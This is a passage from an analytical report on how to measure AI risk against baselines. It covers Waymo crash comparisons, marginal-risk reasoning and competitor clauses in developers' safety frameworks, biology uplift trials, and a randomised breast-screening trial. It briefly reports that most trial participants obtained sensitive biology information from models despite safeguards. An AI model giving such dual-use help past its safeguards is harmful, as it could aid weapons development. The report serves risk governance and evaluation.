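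Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

San Francisco's smaller reduction may partly reflect human crashes missing from the state database. Chen and colleagues note that California requires police agencies to submit only injury crashes, and some submit few or no others. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of the human total in the San Francisco area but 29% in Phoenix, which fits this explanation, although Arizona's lower damage threshold also contributes to the gap. For injury crashes alone, the San Francisco reduction was 76%.

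Teoh and colleagues did not weight districts by Waymo's mileage, and their human data cover whole urban areas, including suburbs. This probably makes the human rate too low for the places where Waymo drives. The effect on injuries is less clear because crashes on slow streets tend to injure fewer people, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes.

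### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its comparison on a website that it updates as new federal crash reports appear. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the human benchmark, and three serious ones, compared with 58 expected. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

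The result for all injuries depends partly on the two corrections. Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles and the benchmark is 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. The weighting by district raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 when Waymo introduced it in October 2024. If it still has the same proportional effect, removing both corrections would leave a reduction of about 66%. That figure is pessimistic because both corrections are reasonable, but even without them most of the advantage would remain.

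Early results rested on much less data. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, or about three crashes. The rate is now higher, but we can't infer much from a change when the earlier count was so small. Waymo has also broadened its definition of an injury crash, and since October 2024 it has included crashes with a reported injury of unknown severity.

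The Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, because the human crash rate there is high. If the true San Francisco benchmark were half of Waymo's figure, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 76%.

### Two human rates for San Francisco

Waymo's human injury-crash rate for San Francisco is 5.3 times the IIHS rate. The table starts from the IIHS figure and applies Waymo's choices one at a time.

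| Change to the human benchmark | Multiplies the rate by | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS rate for 2022–24 | – | 1.27 |
| Use 2022 only | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| Correct for unreported crashes | 1.47 | 2.04 |
| Weight districts by Waymo's mileage | 1.10 to 1.47 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| Everything else, mainly the area covered | 2.2 to 3.0 | 6.71 |

The difference in counting units explains little of the gap. IIHS counted drivers involved in crashes and Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so both count a collision between two moving cars twice.

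The choice of period has a small effect, but that effect is the least certain. Until at least September 2025, Waymo's benchmark files used crash data from 2022. IIHS averaged three years of data, and its human crash rate fell sharply in the last year. The number of injury crashes in the San Francisco area barely changed in 2024, but the official mileage estimate jumped from 8.2 billion to 10.5 billion miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

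The correction for unreported crashes is simple arithmetic. The effect of the weighting is harder to determine from the published results, because the range of 10% to 47% covers several kinds of crash and Waymo's mileage only up to June 2024. Waymo releases crash counts and mileage for each cell, so an analyst could calculate the current effect.

That leaves a factor of between 2.2 and 3.0. Most of it probably comes from the difference in area. IIHS used the San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's original benchmark covered only San Francisco County, which is dense and has a lot of crashes. The factor also reflects differences in how the two teams identified freeways, which vehicles they included and which mileage estimates they used. Nobody can separate these effects using the published rates, because IIHS gives none for the county alone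 and Waymo gives none for the whole urban area. Waymo has also since changed its boundary, and said in its June 2026 update that it had unified its Bay Area service area.

The two sources also give different rates for Waymo's cars. IIHS found five injury crashes in 16 million miles, or 0.31 per million. Waymo reports 0.67 per million over a longer period, partly because it counts every alleged injury, whereas IIHS generally left out crashes in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Each source therefore compares roughly like with like. IIHS compares Waymo crashes that people would report with human drivers' crashes that were reported, and Waymo compares all its known injury crashes with an estimate of all human drivers' injury crashes. Combining Waymo's 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark of 1.27 would give a reduction of only 47%, but it would compare all of Waymo's known injury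 crashes with only the reported ones for human drivers.

Measured consistently, the reduction is about 76% according to IIHS and 90% according to Waymo. These results may not conflict, because the usual 95% range for a count of only five crashes is compatible with a reduction of 43% to 92%.

However, the percentages hide a large disagreement that matters to an authority estimating the net effect, because the first term of that effect is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the miles. Replacing a million miles of human driving with Waymo's prevents about one vehicle's involvement in an injury crash on the IIHS figures, and six on Waymo's. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how many injuries they prevent.

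### Empty cars and tow trucks

Driverless cars often travel empty, for example on the way to collect a passenger. A crash can't injure anyone inside an empty car, so the fleet's injury rate falls even if its driving is no better. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of the crashes involving the 31 empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the other 33.

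*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much empty cars affect the comparison. Among the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with people in them, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The adjustment is imperfect, because a car carrying a passenger may take different routes at different times from one returning to its depot.

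As a rough test, suppose that adjusting for empty cars would raise Waymo's injury rate in the IIHS study by the same proportion as it raised Jang's figure, from 28% to 44%. The rate would rise from 0.28 to about 0.44 per million miles, and the reduction compared with humans would fall from 81% to 71%. Airbags provide another test, because Waymo's fire whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, the same as its reduction in injury crashes, and empty seats can't explain the airbag result.

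Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on what the authority is estimating. If it is judging how well the system drives, it should adjust, because an empty car has fewer people to injure however well it drives. It should not adjust when estimating the net effect, because removing the driver from the car does prevent injuries. It must then count the empty miles as exposure and estimate how many of them are extra traffic.

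Towing distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Analysts often treat towing as a sign of a serious crash, but a fleet may tow a robotaxi because a light knock has put a sensor out of alignment, or because company policy forbids it to continue. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the difference, since the automated vehicle is usually the one hit, often while standing still.

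If any tow counts as serious, the share of reversing crashes among driverless cars appears to be ten times the human share. If only tows of the other vehicle count, the data contain no serious reversing crashes. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by considering why each car was towed.

### Checks by other methods

Insurance claims can provide a baseline without police records. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo's fleet with claims against human drivers. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives that study's results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

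The later study also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which have better brakes and driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. The two sets of figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 15% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Newer vehicles are therefore safer, as Thatcham's proposed comparator assumes, but that difference accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

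Claims data have their own weaknesses. According to Chen and colleagues, the first Swiss Re study assigned human claims to the postcode where the policyholder lived, which may not be where the crash happened, and did not separate freeways from other roads. People may also be quicker to claim against a large company than against another motorist, which would make Waymo look worse. These problems differ from those in police data, so the similar results from the two sources are some evidence that the results are right.

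Jang's main analysis needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crashes among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, using reports from every company that files them. For driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the definitions, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another car hit them from behind, whereas the two numbers are equal among human drivers.

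The mix of crash types doesn't show the crash rate, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix. But the pattern fits the other studies. Waymo reports 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Among two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found two in which the Waymo hit the car in front and 13 in which another car hit the Waymo.

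Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the narratives and apply written rules about which crashes a person would report, which also provides a check on the IIHS judgements. On a sample restricted to match the IIHS one, the model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or maybe reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If the count of driverless Waymo crashes rose in the same proportion, it would be about 79 instead of 64, and the reduction would be 61% instead of 68%.

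Both readings rely on narratives that the companies wrote. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised this from the narrative in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. The model also classed 7.5% of injury crashes as not reportable because the narrative omitted an injury that the company had recorded elsewhere in the same report.

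None of these checks is fully independent of Waymo. It co-wrote the Swiss Re work, its staff wrote the RAVE checklist with IIHS researchers, and IIHS took the fleet's mileage from a Waymo paper. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the operator often holds the most complete data and also has an interest in the result. They recommend open methods and replication by outsiders where possible. Waymo has partly followed this approach by releasing its data, and it credits two outside readers with prompting some of its October 2024 changes.

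Only a very large error in the mileage would reverse the IIHS result. With 64 reportable crashes, Waymo's crash rate would exceed the human rate only if it had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

Mileage is usually unavailable for other companies. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, but could not calculate a comparable rate. Identifying Cruise's driverless crashes also takes care, because Waymo's reports list the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise's list a remote operator. An analyst who searches for "none" therefore gets a sample that is almost entirely Waymo. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Until companies do so, an authority considering another developer's cars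 can use these methods but cannot apply Waymo's results to those cars.

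## Marginal risk and the baseline for general-purpose models

Waymo can be compared with human drivers because both do the same task, and there are counts of crashes and miles for each. A general-purpose AI model may write software, answer questions about medication and help a student with chemistry. No profession does all three, so no single profession can serve as its baseline. Exposure is also hard to define, because counting conversations gives one about a recipe the same weight as one about a virus. The harms that most worry developers, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are too rare for anyone to calculate a reliable rate.

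Developers ask how much a model adds to an existing risk. This is the model's marginal risk, and it depends on a stated baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management instead assesses how severe and how likely a harm is, before and after precautions, and sets a tolerable level. Many AI organisations now rely on marginal risk, but they measure it from different baselines.

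### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is a world without AI, in which people have search engines, textbooks and each other. Developers also compare a new model with models from a past year, their own previous model, or a competitor's.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed at the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 5% | 8 points |
| Best models of 2023 | 6% | 7 points |
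| Developer's previous model | 10% | 3 points |
| Competitor's model | 12% | 1 point |

The developer could truthfully report any figure in the last column. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found the policies inconsistent about which baseline applies.

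Even a "post-AI" baseline is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether it should include the company's own models or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own models, the company can raise its baseline by releasing a more dangerous model.

An analyst can estimate a baseline for cyberattacks because people attacked computer networks long before AI could help them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this with historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates what language models add. It notes that the method doesn't carry over directly to AI systems escaping human control, because that risk has no baseline without AI. All of that risk therefore counts as marginal when the comparison is a world without AI.

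### The case for marginal risk

If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous help, a second developer protects nobody by blocking that help in its own model. Attackers will use the first model, and legitimate biologists will have to put up with the second model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

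A difference is also easier to estimate than a total. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Often nobody knows how frequently either one gets the right answer, because outcomes arrive late or cost too much to collect, but it may still be practical to compare them. The same is true of catastrophic misuse. Expected harm can be written as

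**Expected harm = N × q × H**

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. Nobody knows N or H at all well. But if a model changes only q, they cancel when an analyst divides harm with the model by harm without it. A trial that measures q in both conditions then gives the relative increase.

The relative increase isn't enough to make a decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, but measuring it in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. If 20 groups attempt an attack in a decade and each has a 0.1% chance of success, a model that doubles the chance adds 0.02 expected successful attacks. If 200 groups try, it adds 0.2. The calculation therefore depends on N and H again, and N itself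 may rise if the model encourages people who would otherwise not have tried.

The comparison may also not hold for long after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that other people can fine-tune an open-weight model and weaken its safety protections. A model that adds little risk at release could therefore add more a few months later.

### How small increases accumulate

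Suppose the risk from all available models stands at 100, and a rule lets each new release add up to 10% to the risk already present. If each release adds the full 10%, the first takes the risk to 110, the second to 121 and the eighth to 214, so the risk more than doubles even though every release complies with the rule. Six developers releasing four models each in a year could raise the risk to almost ten times its starting level.

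A fixed baseline would stop this drift at the second release, because 121 is more than 10% above 100. An absolute allowance would only slow it down, since eight releases that each add 10 points would still take the risk to 180. Preventing the drift requires a limit on the total as well as on each step.

The railway rule GAMAB also compares a new system with existing ones, but it doesn't let risk drift upwards in this way because the new system must be at least as good. The drift occurs when the baseline moves and each new system is allowed to be slightly worse than it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It accepts that comparing models can be informative, but rejects making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones.

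Developers know about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls it "risk creep". But the forum sees two drawbacks to a baseline fixed in, say, 2023. Careful developers could fall behind if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

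If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, attacks become easier with or without AI, and an analyst using a 2023 baseline would wrongly attribute the difference to the new model. The analyst can avoid this error by estimating what people could do today without modern AI. That baseline reflects other changes in the world but is unaffected by new AI releases.

The first problem is harder because it comes from how decisions are divided among companies. If an authority refuses one model, the others remain available, so the counterfactual baseline for that decision is post-AI. If the authority is setting a rule for every release, the baseline is a world in which no model had permission. A developer can't withdraw its competitors' models, but an authority may be able to restrict them, so it has less reason to treat their availability as fixed.

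Alaga and Chen don't reject post-AI baselines outright. They want developers to state which kind of baseline they use, to be more open about risk factors, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### Competitors as the baseline

A developer that uses a competitor's model as its baseline might weaken its own safeguards because the competitor's are weak. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the use of such baselines. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to them explicitly or implicitly.

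OpenAI's clause, the most detailed, let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's version allowed weaker safeguards because its own addition to the risk "would be small". Google DeepMind could lower the security around a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of less secure public models. Microsoft compared its models with tools that included "currently available open-weights models", and Amazon compared its own with existing tools "such as internet search".

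Meta's test was the narrowest. A model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models and an attacker could succeed with either. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use the other, so neither model meets the test, even though withdrawing both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops mesothelioma after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own conduct made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

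Before relying on such a clause, a developer has to establish three facts:

1. The competitor's model has passed a dangerous capability threshold.
2. Its safeguards are weaker than the developer's own.
3. Weakening the developer's safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find it difficult to judge whether a model has passed a capability threshold, even when the model is their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may exaggerate what the model can do or keep its safeguards secret. Commercial pressure also gives the company making the assessment a reason to interpret the evidence in its own favour.

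The third fact depends on the kind of risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which the total would stay the same if the two models were equally capable:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the less protected model exists and can help them. Many might simply use the best-known model.
- **Low switching costs.** They can move to it easily. Someone used to a chatbot may struggle to run an open-weight model.
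- **No complementarity.** Using both models gives them no more help than using one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths.

These conditions greatly narrow the argument that help is already freely available. It applies to a capable attacker who has already found the other model, but less well to someone who hasn't looked for one.

The argument hardly works for accidents, because a competitor's less safe model does nothing to protect a developer's own users. Suppose a careful developer has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in every million, while a competitor has 5 million users and harms four per million. In total, 10 + 20 = 30 people are seriously harmed. If the careful developer lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, the total rises to 60. Even if keeping strict safeguards drove half its users to the competitor,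 the total would be 45.

Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second could double the probability. But when the individual risks are very high, marginal risk becomes misleadingly small. A discussion under *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two of them together have a 96% chance of causing at least one, and the third raises that to 99.2%. The third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, although its own project is 80% likely to end in disaster.

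The post compares this reasoning to defending a laboratory with poor security that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other laboratories' recklessness wouldn't make that risk acceptable. The analogy is good as a point about responsibility, but it doesn't address a developer's belief that its presence makes the whole field safer. That is a claim about net effect, so it needs evidence about what competitors would do if the developer stopped.

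### Anthropic's revision and the EU Code

That claim became central to Anthropic's policy in 2026. The company had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

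Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic previously started with strong planned safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts with a more modest set and adds stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The revision did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. They still worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures.

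Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, sets conditions on marginal risk arguments. If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument to proceed, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to secure regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when it adds little to them.

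The policy uses both kinds of baseline. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need. A footnote gives a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of the baseline for this comparison. The capability test therefore uses a pre-AI baseline, while the decision to proceed can use a post-AI one. This combination is reasonable because the fixed test keeps the accumulated risk visible. But Anthropic makes the decision itself, and only some of its reports require outside review.

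Anthropic can also pause releases when its policy doesn't require it. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that dropping the pledge didn't rule out pauses. The policy requires a delay only for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Even then, the requirement applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. Outside those situations, an authority can't tell from the policy when Anthropic would pause.

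The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers that sign it can meet duties under the AI Act. Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces, requires "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve company frameworks, and none reached 25% for defining risk tolerances that outsiders could verify. It also marked Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

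On Williams and colleagues' reading, Commitment 6 of the Code appears to permit such comparisons for security measures when the comparator is an open model. Thieves gain little from stealing a model if they can download an equivalent. Williams and colleagues think the Code is less clear about safety measures, which affect what a model does for its own users. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies following the Code that lists "similarly safe or safer models" under risk acceptance. Using a comparator that is itself safe avoids the worst feature of the competitor clauses, that the least careful company can set the standard.

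### What uplift trials have found

Developers often estimate marginal risk by measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify a study's design or the quantity the study estimates. Trials described as measuring uplift differ in both.

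The two largest trials in the table below appeared in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices at computers (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026), and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested them in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The AI developer Reflection describes a smaller trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The 2025 results come from a comparison of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

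| Trial | Task | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Laboratory work | 10 | No AI | Trend favouring AI, but too few people |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Test of weapons-related uplift | Small groups | No model | 2.53 times the score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 57 | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
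| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 153 | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection | Hypothetical planning exercise | 20 | A competitor's model, Kimi K3 | No significant difference |

Knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it, so the results from Zhang and Hong can differ without contradicting each other. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The group with AI still got further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

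Hong's main result is also much less certain than it looks from the two percentages, because only nine people finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weak evidence of a benefit, but fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models don't provide a fourfold benefit in laboratory work.

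The comparison group determines the baseline. Zhang and Hong both blocked AI for their control groups, so they measured uplift from a pre-AI baseline. Reflection gave ten people its own model, Beam, and ten people a competitor's model, Kimi K3, so its trial measured only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3. That comparison can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model materially helps novices, because both might help a great deal. Supporting it would require a group without AI, or evidence that the plans from both groups were poor. With 20 participants and one large outlier, the trial couldn't reliably rank the two models either.

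None of the participants was a real attacker. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were undergraduates, who received hourly pay and worked in a fully equipped laboratory. They didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so success in the trial would not mean they could carry out an attack. But a determined attacker might use AI better than they did. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

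Novices are only one group of concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a state programme may gain proportionally less because it is already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when the state has specialists and advanced equipment. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user.

Safeguards make both large trials harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so they measured how much the models could help rather than how much the public versions would. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. An authority deciding on a release needs to know both how much a model can help and how reliably its safeguards block that help.

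Results also become outdated quickly. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the newest models they used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Eight days before the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used. The results from the internet control group should stay useful longer because they don't depend on any model. Researchers could give the same tasks to similar novices with a newer model, then compare the results with the 2025 control group's as well as with the latest competitor's, to see how much uplift has accumulated between releases.

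## Trials and roll-outs that make the counterfactual observable

In the biology trials, researchers could observe the baseline because they assigned some novices to work without AI. Waymo's crash comparisons have no such group, so analysts construct one from police records and disagree about how to adjust the data. The benefit of assignment is clearest in medical AI, because a hospital can use a system for some patients and not for others.

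If a coin toss decides who gets the system, the two groups will on average be alike in age, health and everything else, including things that nobody measured. The group without the system then shows roughly what would have happened to the other group:

**Estimated effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it**

The groups can still differ by chance, but a confidence interval accounts for this, and a larger trial narrows the interval. The interval doesn't account for unmeasured differences, such as those between passengers who choose robotaxis and passengers who don't.

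### Six designs, from strongest to weakest

Authorities often have to settle for something weaker than individual random assignment.

| Design | What must hold | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise individuals | One person's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome | Radiologists learn from the AI and then read the comparison group's scans differently |
| Randomise whole sites | There are enough sites for chance to balance them | One of only four hospitals is a specialist cancer centre |
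| Introduce the system at sites in random order | The analysis can separate the system's effect from other changes over time | A better treatment arrives late in the trial, when most sites already have the system |
| Compare trends in places that adopt the system and places that don't | Both trends would have been the same without it | Hospitals buy AI in the same year that they hire more radiologists |
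| Run the system silently beside current practice | Staff would act on its output as the analyst assumes | Radiologists dismiss many correct alerts |
| Replay past cases in simulation | The past cases include every kind of failure that matters | The system causes crashes of a kind that human drivers never had |

Randomising sites rather than individual patients makes a trial much less precise, because patients at one hospital resemble each other. Analysts account for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per site and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at the same site. With 20 hospitals, 1,000 patients at each and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial's 20,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,820 patients randomised individually.

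A stepped-wedge trial, which introduces the system to sites in random order, is easier to negotiate because every site eventually gets the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of this kind at four stroke centres.

Comparing trends between hospitals that adopt AI and those that don't requires no random assignment. Suppose missed cancers fall from 20 to 14 per 10,000 patients at the adopting hospitals and from 20 to 17 elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison gives an estimate of six missed cancers prevented by the AI per 10,000 patients, while comparing trends gives three. Even the lower estimate is too high if the adopting hospitals also reduced missed cancers by hiring more staff.

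### The Swedish breast-screening trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. To its researchers' knowledge, it was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. After a radiographer took a woman's mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned it to one of two reading procedures (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Only 172 of the 106,106 women who attended opted out, so the participants closely resembled the ordinary screening population.

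In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in European screening. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so that the best readers could not choose one group.

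| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports that this rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from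 35% lower to 18% higher.

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and the trial narrowly met that test. It did not show that AI lowers the rate. A screening programme that adopts the procedure on this evidence therefore accepts a small chance of somewhat more interval cancers to save radiologists a lot of time. Whether 20% was the right margin depends on how much the saved time is worth to patients, which is a value judgement rather than a statistical question.

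The saving also depends on the comparator. Radiologists in the AI group made about 1.15 readings per woman. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the same procedure would increase the workload by about 15%.

The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, so using AI for one group may have changed how they read scans for the other, which individual randomisation assumes does not happen. AI raised detection by about 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with it. If they also became better at reading without it, the comparison group did better than it would have if they had never used AI, and the trial understates the benefit. The trial overstates the benefit if relying on AI weakened their unaided skills.

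### Why finding more cancers may not reduce harm

Some cancers would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to surgery and other treatment she doesn't need. Even finding a dangerous cancer earlier helps only if earlier treatment changes the outcome.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in that group and 93 in the comparison group, a difference of 11. If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, the difference should have been close to 76. Randomisation made the groups alike, so unless chance explains the gap, the comparison group probably contains about 65 similar undiagnosed cancers. Some will appear later, perhaps when they are harder to treat, and others may never cause symptoms. The results so far can't show how many of each there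 are.

The trial's sensitivity figures don't resolve this. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. But finding more harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one reported.

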